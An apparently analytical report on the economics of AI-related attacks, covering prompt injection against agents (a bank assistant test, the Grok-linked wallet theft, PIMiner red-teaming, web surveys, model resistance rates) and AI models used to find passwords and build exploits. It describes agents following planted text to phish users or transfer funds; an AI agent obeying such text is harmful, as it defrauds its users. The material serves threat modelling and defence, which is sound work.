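An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as shopping or answering email for its user, may read a stranger's message and act on it before any person has seen it. Attackers can exploit this by putting text instructions for the agent in a web page, email or document, a technique called prompt injection.

These agents are vulnerable because the language model receives both the developer's instructions and the content the agent fetches from outside as text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) points out that many applications cannot reliably separate the two.

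An attacker therefore needs hardly any equipment. AudioHijack required data-centre processors to prepare a recording, and an SMS blaster required a car and a driver, but here the attacker only has to write a web page. The attacker doesn't need their own access to the user's accounts, because the agent already has access and permission to use them.

### From planted text to unauthorised action

A test on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows how such an attack works. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe sending a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the records, including the description written by a stranger, and passed them to its language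 model. The model treated the description as an instruction, and the assistant delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a company that sells protection for AI agents. Nobody lost money in their test, and the customer would still have had to believe the message. An attacker could skip that step if the agent made payments itself.

For an attack of this kind to succeed, the agent generally has to come across the hidden instructions, the model has to follow them, the agent has to have permission for the action, and the attacker has to be able to keep the proceeds. The falling cost of writing the instructions helps the attacker only with the first step.

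The marginal cost of an attack also depends on the channel. Each transfer costs the attacker two cents, whereas a web page that agents already visit can reach more of them at little extra cost, as phishing does.

### What the attacks cost

The lowest published price for developing attacks comes from research on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before attackers do. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an automated system that tries an injection, analyzes the result and tries again, keeping notes it can use against other models. Building up those notes cost about $20 in API fees for querying the target models. Earlier methods that train an attacking model can need 10,000 queries, which may cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5.

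The $20 excludes the researchers' time and the Claude Code subscription that powered the attacking side. But it includes the cost of running the target model for each test, which a real attacker might not have to pay, because in a real attack the victim or the victim's provider pays for the agent that reads the text.

People without these skills can apparently rent a tool. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that sellers on criminal forums advertise programs that generate emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. If the tools worked reliably, prompt injection would be a commoditised attack. But Proofpoint describes them as experimental and doubts that agents would process one of the samples as its maker intended. As with the £22,000 car-theft device, the advertised price is not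 evidence that anyone has paid it.

Proofpoint has also seen less criminal interest in attacking AI systems than many security managers expected. It speculates that this is because deceiving people still works very well. A criminal with a profitable phishing business has little reason to try a method that may fail, even one that costs $150 a month.

### Small gains multiplied by many agents

A single injection may earn an attacker very little. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks by agents that trade after reading the news. Planted instructions changed the agent's decision in only 14% of trials, while false news changed it in 62%. An agent misled by false news is still following its user's instructions, so this is not strictly prompt injection, but the attacker uses the same channel and pays the same price. Writing either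 with a language model costs less than a cent, and posting it costs practically nothing.

One false item changed the value of the victim's account by an average of only $30 or $125, depending on the direction of the trade, and Wang and Saxena attribute most of this to ordinary market movements. The orders were much larger than these changes. In a longer campaign, each injection led an agent to place about $16,000 of orders, out of the $20,000 it could spend. Many agents may read the same post, and if 1,000 of them reacted the same way, they would place about $16 million of orders.

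The attacker doesn't receive that money. To profit, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents, which requires capital and a brokerage account, usually in a real name. Wang and Saxena estimate a gain of about $10 per agent, or $10,000 from 1,000 agents, but they did not measure it. The attacker also has to tailor each post to one company, because news written about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time.

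Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. But GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials against five of the strongest attacks, so a more capable model did not remove the problem. In a threat model, the number of agents that read the same feed and react the same way may matter more than the loss to any one user.

### Customers who want a refund

The attacker may also be an ordinary customer. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 scripts in which customers sought refunds, rebookings and other concessions that company policy did not allow. The scripts covered ten kinds of service, and Zhang tested them on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Airline support was the easiest service to manipulate, and DeepSeek v3.2 the most susceptible model.

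Such a customer already has an account and a reason to write, so the fixed cost is close to zero and each attempt takes a few minutes. A refund also arrives as a legitimate payment, so the customer doesn't need a money mule, but the company knows who received it and can close the account. People who would never buy a criminal tool may not think of themselves as attackers when they argue with a chatbot, and a threat model that lists only professional criminals would miss them.

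Zhang measured what the agents said in their first reply, as scored by two AI judges. The agents had no tools and could not issue refunds, so the study did not measure losses. A company that checks each promised refund against its records would lose less than the scores suggest, but a customer who kept arguing might do better than Zhang's scripts did.

### What researchers have found on the web

Khodayari and Acharya searched an archive of 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for injections. They found 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387, which they sorted by purpose. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the counts below add up to more than the total.

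| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing information | 13 |

In the main archive, the site's own operator had introduced 81% of the injections, so most were not the work of intruders. Another 18% were in material from contributors, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. Khodayari and Acharya class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to a program copying the site may well regard it as self-defence. In 48 cases, the aim was to promote a job candidate to an automated recruiter.

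Of the 13 attempts at stealing information, nine targeted the hidden instructions a developer had given an AI system, and four targeted other secrets. In a survey published in April 2026, Google found a similar mixture, including search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and harmless pranks such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. It found only a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, and most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors.

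Google also reported that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't give the number of cases, so the absolute increase may have been small. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's survey, describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. That description is fair as long as readers don't assume that every trap is meant to steal something. Many of the traps are also old. About two-thirds of the archived pages that Khodayari and Acharya could check had contained an injection a year earlier.

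But the surveys could easily have missed thefts. Both searched public pages for known phrases, so they did not cover private email and missed most social media. A website can also show an injection only to selected agents. Thieves have more reason than pranksters to avoid familiar wording, so the count of 13 is a minimum and a poor basis for estimating crime.

### Attempts at theft and known losses

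*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In one, attackers disguised a page as software documentation and tried to make coding agents pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. In the other, attackers imitated a cryptocurrency service and tried to persuade agents that the imitation was the genuine site.

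Zscaler ran its own agent on the pages with 26 models, and the agent made the $3 payment with four of them. The share of real visits that would have ended in a payment may differ, because some models have far more users than others and many agents cannot pay for anything. Zscaler did not report how much real victims lost. The first site was also meant to defraud human developers, so targeting agents too probably cost its owners very little.

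The clearest theft took place on 4 May 2026, when an attacker took 3 billion tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Bankr, a trading service that accepts commands in ordinary language, could move money from the wallet. The attacker posted a disguised message to Grok, and Grok and Bankr together transferred the tokens to the attacker. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The OECD summary is automatically generated, but other outlets also reported the theft.

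According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker did not need the wallet's private key, the secret that normally authorises payments, because the linked systems in effect accepted public text as permission to spend. CryptoSlate also found that a membership token in the wallet had widened its transfer privileges, so the theft depended on what the agents could do as well as on their accepting the text.

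ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that about 80% of the money came back after somebody identified and contacted the attacker. If that is right, the lasting loss was around $35,000. Cryptocurrency transfers spare a thief the risk that a bank will reverse the payment, but they leave a public record.

BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reported that, in another incident at Bankr, an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets and Bankr had promised to reimburse the owners. The investigation was ongoing, and access to a wallet is not by itself evidence of prompt injection, so it would be wrong to add these losses to those from the first case.

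In the news, research tests can look very similar to real crimes. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in ten days in July. In November, PYMNTS reported in *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale had bypassed users' spending policies. These tests are important warnings about what agents might do with real money, but they are not crimes.

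Researchers had compromised real applications with planted text by 2023, according to earlier work that Wang, Yin and colleagues cite. The Grok theft came about three years later, though earlier thefts may have gone unrecognised.

### How well models resist

Studies measure resistance so differently that a percentage is nearly useless without the test conditions. The table gives results from two studies published in 2026. Wang, Yin and colleagues used two sets of tasks, one of 21 and one of 30, and counted a task as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

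| Study | Model | Attempts allowed | Did the attacker adapt? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and Acharya | Closed models, average | 1 | No | 0.6% |
| Khodayari and Acharya | Small open models, plain text | 1 | No | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 10 | Yes | 4.8% and 3.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 10 | Yes | 42.9% and 40.0% |
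| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Up to 10 | Yes | 61.9% and 53.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 10 | Yes | 76.2% and 86.7% |

Khodayari and Acharya took 100 injections from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise those pages. Their study therefore measured how models respond to injections already on the web, most of them crude and many of them years old. The models could not pay for anything or send messages. The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials. In six trials across the whole study, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

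Some models followed fewer injections when they received a page's full code instead of plain text, partly because the code showed which text a human visitor would not see. But the code was also much longer, and about a fifth of those trials ended in an error. Failing to read a page protects an agent from injections in it but leaves the agent of little use.

Wang and colleagues measured something closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded on 29% of the tasks in the smaller set at the first attempt and on 43% within ten attempts. In an earlier public competition on the same kind of task, human attackers averaged a success rate of only 1% per attempt. A buyer who saw only the competition result would think the model much safer than one who saw both.

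Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than the other models, but each of its figures is based on a single successful attack in that set of tasks. One success in 21 is consistent with a true rate of well under 1% or of more than 20%. Most of the models in the table date from 2025 and their developers have since released successors, so a threat model for a newer product should not use these percentages. Developers such as Anthropic also test resistance before releasing a model, but their figures are comparable with these only if their tests allowed as many attempts and let the attacker learn from failure.

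Google's security staff do not expect a permanent solution to indirect prompt injection. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on."

### One attempt and a million

A 1% success rate is low for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N, and the average number of successes is 0.01 × N.

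**Illustrative calculation: a success rate of 1%**

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 10,000 |

The figures in the middle column hold only if attempts are independent, which was far from true for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a 29% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would have succeeded on about 97% of the tasks. The actual figure was 43%, even though the attacker was learning. Presumably some tasks were easy to attack, while almost no attack worked on others.

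The last column does not assume that attempts are independent. If the success rate across a million users is 1%, the average is 10,000 victims either way. But when a million people use the same model and their agents read the same text, the attack may work on nearly all of them or nearly none, so a 1% risk could mean a 1% chance of about a million victims. A developer who tests each model once and reports an average would not be able to distinguish that risk from one that consistently produces about 10,000 victims.

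Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the few that still work. His argument is persuasive when one success reveals a valuable secret and the attacker can keep varying the method, but it is too pessimistic about fraud that depends on volume.

Suppose an injection always works without a filter and each success earns the attacker €0.50 on average (these numbers are invented). Sending injections in a million bank transfers of €0.02 each would cost €20,000 and bring in €500,000. A filter that stops 99% of them would cut the revenue to €5,000, so the attacker would lose €15,000. A web page could still be profitable despite the same filter, because its author pays nothing extra for each agent that reads it. A million visits would bring in €5,000, minus the cost of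 writing the page and attracting the agents.

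## AI as cheap labour for attackers

An attacker can also use a language model to search stolen files, look for flaws in software or carry out an intrusion. Skilled people used to do most of this work. Their time was expensive, so ordinary users and the makers of obscure products could reasonably assume that nobody would bother to attack them.

### Reaching many victims or adapting to each

The choice between breadth and depth that Carlini and colleagues describe depends mostly on labour. A fraudster who spends a week studying a finance director writes a much better letter than one who sends everybody the same text, but reaches only one possible victim in that time.

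Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to use language models to tailor extortion to each victim after a break-in, and to find flaws in programs with only a few hundred users.

Their examples include connected devices in the home. Criminals who take over thousands of these devices mostly use them to flood websites with traffic, because an internet connection is the only thing they all have in common. A model could check what each device can do and listen for something valuable through any that have a microphone.

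Model errors are less of a problem for criminals than for most businesses. If errors spoil one attempt in ten, an attacker loses about a tenth of the takings, while a business would also have to deal with dissatisfied customers.

### What a stolen password had to be worth

To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but just under 70% of the items it flagged were really passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct, but the cheapest suitable services cost about $60 to $100.

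The model therefore cost $58.50 to $98.50 more and found roughly 300 more passwords, so each additional password cost 20 to 33 cents. Carlini and colleagues put the threshold slightly higher, calculating that the model was worth its extra cost if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents, or a stolen credit card number more than $4.48. They assumed that filtering out false alarms cost nothing.

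These thresholds are now out of date. People send fewer passwords by email than they did in 2002, so a modern collection would probably yield fewer, and each would cost more to find. But models have also become cheaper. GPT-4o-mini, one of the cheapest in the test, already cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. If the Enron search had cost $6 to $10, each additional password would have cost at most 3 cents.

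Secrets without a fixed format were much more expensive to find. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably detect that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, that would be $20 per employee. A blackmailer might easily get $20 from someone with such a secret, but would also have to pay to search the emails of everyone without one.

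### What the work cost in 2026

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues had a model check 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for security flaws. They spent $90 on computing for each serious flaw it found, which they thought was still too much for an attack to be profitable. The model could not build a working attack, and people had to check its reports.

Newer models can do much more of this work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published costs for a model that their employer, Anthropic, at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on a simulated company network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Taking over this network requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated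 20 hours. The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) cites AISI's research paper for the cost of an earlier model's best attempt.

| Model | Task | Published cost | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Checking 200 browser extensions | $270 | 19 real flaws, 3 of them serious | People checked all 54 reports |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Searching the OpenBSD operating system 1,000 times | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | None during the search |
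| Claude Mythos Preview | Searching FFmpeg, a video program, several hundred times | About $10,000 | Several important flaws | None during the search |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Building an exploit for a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 | A working exploit in half a day | None after the first instruction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated intrusion | About $80 for the best attempt | 22 of 32 steps | Testers provided network access |
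| Claude Mythos Preview | Simulated intrusion | – | All 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts | Testers provided network access |

The published costs include model use but not the staff who set up the tests and checked the results. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it, so someone hoping to find a similar flaw should expect to spend a good deal more, perhaps thousands of dollars. The Linux exploit was also a success chosen for publication. Mythos Preview tried to build exploits for 40 known flaws and succeeded with more than half.

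The lowest cost figures are for attacks on small pieces of software. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that spent an average of 8.9 cents on each package of JavaScript code, and 8.4 cents on each package it managed to exploit. The second figure excludes money spent on packages it failed to exploit. Exploiting a package in a test is also easier than breaking into a business that uses it, because the business may not use the faulty part.

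A large number of findings can exaggerate the threat. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes possible flaws from those a program's maintainers accept as genuine and those an attacker could realistically exploit. Mythos Preview's thousands of findings are therefore not thousands of ready-made attacks. But attackers clearly need less skill than before. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

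The evidence is weaker for personalised fraud. The FBI's figures for complaints that mention AI do not measure how much work AI saved the criminals.

### The cost of a successful intrusion

A criminal who doesn't mind failing needs to know the average cost of a successful attack, which is the cost of each attempt divided by the chance that it works. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends this measure for attackers who have little money, aim at many systems and do not need to break into any particular one.

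AISI did not publish a price for Mythos Preview's attempts, but we estimate that one as long as Opus 4.6's best attempt would have cost roughly $400, because Mythos Preview cost five times as much for the same amount of text. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, so each completed intrusion would have cost about $1,300. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent result of six in ten, which would halve the cost to about $670. By comparison, 20 hours of a specialist's time would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of the model then became the first to complete all of AISI's simulations.

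Real intrusions would be harder because the simulated network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, say that tests probably need to include active defenders because simpler tests no longer challenge AI agents.

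Spending more on each attempt raises the chance of success, but with diminishing returns. In another study, AISI found that each doubling of the amount of text a model could process raised its success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The average attempt cost around $10. Suppose $10 gives a 30% chance of success and each doubling adds five points (both percentages are invented). Reaching 50% would take four doublings, or $160 per attempt. A success would cost $320 on average, compared with $33 using $10 attempts. An attacker who wants one particular company may have to pay the higher price, while one who will take any victim does better to make cheap attempts on many.

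### Why small organisations might become targets

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations have escaped serious attacks mainly because skilled criminals are scarce. They call these organisations "trailing-edge organizations", meaning those with old software, few security staff and slow updates. In a British government survey that they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. This neglect was fairly rational while vulnerable organisations far outnumbered the people able to attack them.

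Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by doing the skilled work and by letting less skilled people launch attacks. It may also make attackers harder to identify, since investigators often recognise them by the tools they reuse and the hours they work.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small organisation could become worth attacking. Suppose a ransom attack on a dental practice costs $5,000 in skilled labour and $1,000 for everything else, including laundering the money and the risk of arrest. One attempt in ten succeeds and brings in $20,000, so the attacker receives an average of $2,000 per attempt and loses $4,000. If AI cuts the labour cost to $500, the attacker makes an average profit of $500. If the practice then turns on automatic updates and halves the attacker's success rate, the attacker loses an average of $500 per attempt and would only break even if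 labour were free.

Security updates have to be fast. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. A two-week delay in updating was easier to justify when attackers also needed weeks.

Some of these organisations are large. Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, a credit agency that lost records on about 148 million Americans in 2017 after failing to update one old application. Their argument is about neglected systems, which small organisations are more likely to have because they can't afford specialists.

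In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack by estimating the number of attackers and attempts, the success rate and the harm from each successful attack. They estimated that AI increased the expected harm from seven of the nine, with the largest increase in phishing by low-skilled attackers. In their model, ransomware attacks on small firms became more common and more successful, while those on large firms changed little.

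These estimates are opinions. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the others. The models also assessed the ransomware scenario, and there the human experts expected a much larger increase than the models did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The estimates also assume the AI systems of late 2025, which could not do what Mythos Preview did a few months later.

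News reports such as BNN Bloomberg's *New era of cybercrime leaves small businesses vulnerable to sophisticated attacks* (2026) now make the same claim as Murphy and Stone. A count of successful attacks on small firms before and after these models appeared would be better evidence.

### Harm after defenders use AI too

Defenders can use the same models, so an increase in what attackers can do does not necessarily mean an equal increase in harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. This is a gross figure, calculated as if defenders gained nothing from AI.

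They then relax this assumption for phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, which account for $49.65 billion of the total. The total would fall to $55.5 billion if defenders' AI prevented a quarter of this harm, and to $30.7 billion if it prevented three quarters. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attacks.

Even these lower figures may overstate the net harm, because Anterola and colleagues apply the reductions only to the additional harm from AI. A better email filter would also stop some phishing done without AI. The researchers put the existing harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so if defenders' AI reduced that by 14%, it would cancel out the $67.9 billion. We therefore can't tell from this calculation whether total harm will rise or fall. Its inputs are mostly the researchers' own guesses, and the $500 billion could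 be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

A small organisation's protection depends largely on who runs its systems. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to help defenders most against common attacks, and large technology companies already use it widely for this. A dental practice that rents its email and file storage from one of these companies gets the protection automatically, but a practice that runs its own old server does not. Neither does a firm that sells a few thousand voice-controlled locks and runs its own server for them, so its threat model should not assume that the firm is too small to attack.

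Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help defenders write fixes, track equipment and notice intruders, and think defenders may eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection. But companies already have many fixes they have not installed. In April 2026, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws Mythos Preview had found, partly because people were still checking the reports. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

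Buying more computing power may not help defenders as much as it helps attackers. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) point out in *Beyond Success Rate* that tests of security agents usually focus on attacks and allow generous computing budgets. When they tested agents on investigating suspicious activity, which is a defender's job, they found that success depended more on using tools carefully and finding the right records than on how much reasoning the budget allowed.

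### Costs that AI has not removed

Criminals with cheaper labour still have to collect money from their victims. WannaCry, a ransom attack that spread by itself in 2017, hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but Murphy and Stone report that victims paid only about $250,000. The attackers' motive is unclear, but a profit-seeking gang with the same results would have gained little from cheaper labour.

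A simple check on payments can also stop an attack that costs almost nothing. In another of their 2025 tests, Carlini and colleagues had a model operate a bank's website as if an attacker had taken over a customer's session. The model could fill in a $500 transfer for about $3 in computing. But the bank requires a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, so a real thief would have needed the customer's help. Letting an assistant pay new recipients without such a confirmation removes this protection.

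Laundering money requires accounts that banks will accept or people willing to move it. AI may help to recruit these people or forge their documents, but recruits can still get caught, cheat their employers or demand a larger share. Cryptocurrency has probably done more than AI to reduce the cost of laundering. Carlini and colleagues cite Bitcoin as an earlier technology that changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier.

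Attacks that require physical presence also remain expensive. A model can find a flaw in a smart lock remotely, but someone still has to go to the house to burgle it. Makers should therefore reconsider threats they excluded for requiring expertise, such as remote theft of messages, sooner than threats they excluded for requiring physical presence, such as burglary.

The risk of arrest may fall for people who work entirely online, if Murphy and Stone are right that AI will make attacks harder to trace. But attackers can still be arrested even if they work far from their targets. Murphy and Stone mention that the American authorities had an alleged Chinese hacker arrested while he was travelling in Italy. In Murray and colleagues' estimates, more attempts per attacker were never the largest source of additional harm, partly because each attempt risks detection and requires servers and other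 infrastructure.

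## What the six cases share and where they differ

Criminals have built businesses on some of these attacks but ignored cheaper ones. The prices in the table are published figures or rough estimates, and the first and later prices for an attack are not always for the same thing.

| | Covert audio | Keyless car theft | Fake masts | Cloned voices | Hidden instructions | AI as cheap labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
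| First price | Under $3, plus a phone (2017) | $100–$1,000 (2011) | About $229,000 per police device (2010–14) | Unknown | Unknown | $90 per serious flaw found (2025) |
| Later price | About $1 of computing per clip (2026) | $22 in parts (2017); up to £22,000 ready-made (2025) | $700–$10,000 | $5 a month (2024) | About $20 to develop (2026) | About $670 per simulated intrusion (2026) |
| Skill needed | Specialist | Little, with a bought device | Little, for the driver | Little to clone a voice; more for large frauds | Little to write; more to beat newer models | Some, and falling |
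| Physical presence | Usually, until 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Years from demonstration to documented crime | None documented after 9 | 11 at most | Unknown; crime may have come first | Unknown; crime by 2019 | About 3 | Unknown |
| Known users | Researchers, contestants | Organised gangs | Police; fraud groups with hired drivers | Fraudsters, a political consultant | Website owners, pranksters, a few thieves | Researchers; criminal use unmeasured |
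| Main harm | None documented | Perhaps 54,000 thefts a year in England and Wales | $3.13 billion in reported losses in China in 2015 | Fraud; total unknown | One theft of $150,000–$200,000, reportedly mostly returned | Unknown |
| Response | Comparing several microphones | Newer keys, a ban on devices | Arrests, turning off 2G | Checking through a second channel | More resistant models, filters | Faster updates, AI for defenders |

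The cases show no standard warning period between a demonstration and the first crime. The gap was about three years for prompt injection and at most eleven years, possibly zero, for car relays. Covert audio has gone nine years without a documented crime.

Car relays, fake phone masts and cloned voices are now established criminal methods. Covert audio is not, and prompt injection has led to few known thefts. Nobody has measured how much crime depends on AI labour, so the AI labour case is a weak test of any explanation for these differences.

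### Cheap equipment and ready-made products

Cheap equipment has not been enough to make covert audio spread. The parts cost less than $3 in 2017, but the only known users are still researchers and contestants. Prompt injections cost almost nothing to write, and people have planted thousands on web pages, but very few of these were attempts to steal.

Expensive equipment doesn't always keep criminals away, either. Gangs apparently pay up to £22,000 for a car-theft device. If a fake mast really earned $1,400 a day, as reports from China suggested, it would have earned back even the average price American police paid for one in about five and a half months, unless it was seized first. The best support for the price explanation comes from people who had no criminal business to fund their equipment, such as the consultant who bought a fake Biden recording for $150.

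The availability of ready-made products fits the record better. Thieves could buy a finished relay device, hired drivers ran fake masts from a phone app, and anyone could subscribe to a voice-cloning service. The studies of covert audio mention no comparable product for sale. Prompt injection fits less well. Sellers already advertise tools for it, but these may not work, and the thief who emptied the Grok wallet apparently needed only a suitable message.

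But a product can result from crime as well as cause it. A seller has more reason to develop a theft device once thieves are making money, so the profits may come first. In either case, the appearance of a working product is a useful warning for threat modelers.

### A route to money and the risk of arrest

All three established crimes give the criminal something to keep or sell, such as a car or a bank transfer. The early inaudible commands could put a phone into airplane mode or start a video call, which is a nuisance to the owner but worth very little to a thief.

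A television broadcast could already reach many assistants at once. Gillin (2018) mentions that *South Park* and Burger King had both set off people's assistants as stunts. These commands were audible, and a thief can't easily buy television time anonymously. Still, the stunts suggest that the need to stand near a speaker was not the only thing holding criminals back. Even someone who could reach a million speakers in 2018 would have had trouble making money from them.

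Figures from older internet crime show how little access alone can be worth. Herley cites a market in which hijacked computers in developed countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

Having a way to make money from an attack explains theft much better than it explains other attacks. Most of the injections researchers found on the web were meant to disrupt AI systems or protect content, and the fake Biden call was meant to keep voters at home.

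Low risk of arrest explains the least. It may help explain fraud with cloned voices, which criminals can commit from another country. But car thieves and mast drivers have to work near their victims, and Chinese police arrested mast operators in large numbers without ending the fraud. The organisers had moved much of the risk to drivers who needed the money. Prompt injection can also be done from abroad, yet it has produced few known thefts. We can't test this explanation as fairly as the others, because we have no figures for the chance of arrest per attempt in any of the six cases.

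### Most known weaknesses go unused

Covert audio looks less unusual when compared with software flaws. Allodi and Etalle review studies that found, even after accounting for observation bias, that attackers actively used only a fraction of the tens of thousands of known flaws. Most attacks used only a handful of flaws. Exploit kits were used in millions of attacks, but each kit contained at most ten exploits, and only three or four in the years before 2017. Attackers kept using the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

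The same concentration appears among zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about before the software's maker can fix them. One study in the review found fewer than 20 zero-days in a historical record of attacks worldwide. Two of them accounted for two million attacks, and the rest accounted for about a hundred thousand times fewer.

More recent figures are similar. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, less than 0.75% of the more than 200,000 flaws published. The paper also cites a finding that only 6% of exploited flaws ever affected more than one organisation in 100. If that percentage held for the catalogue, about 89 flaws, or roughly one in 2,200 of those published, would have affected that many organisations. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different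 sources and the catalogue can include only exploitation that somebody noticed.

AI could have changed this by making flaws much easier to find. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied large American technology firms to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Relative to Chinese technology firms without access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the American firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws did not change.

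Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders find and fix flaws before attackers used them. But many of the additional flaws may have been ones that no attacker would have bothered with. In that case, the share of flaws that were exploited would have fallen only because the total had grown, and the firms' customers would face as many exploited flaws as before. Either way, doubling the number of known flaws did not double the attacks, at least during the first few months and while outsiders had only weaker models.

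### Why possible attacks never come

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users escape harm even though they ignore most security advice. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, but estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

They give five reasons why an attack may not pay:

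- It works on too few people.
- The average victim has too little worth taking.
- Several attackers reach the same victims and have to share the proceeds.
- Attackers have an easier way to get something equally valuable.
- Fraud checks stop the money from leaving.

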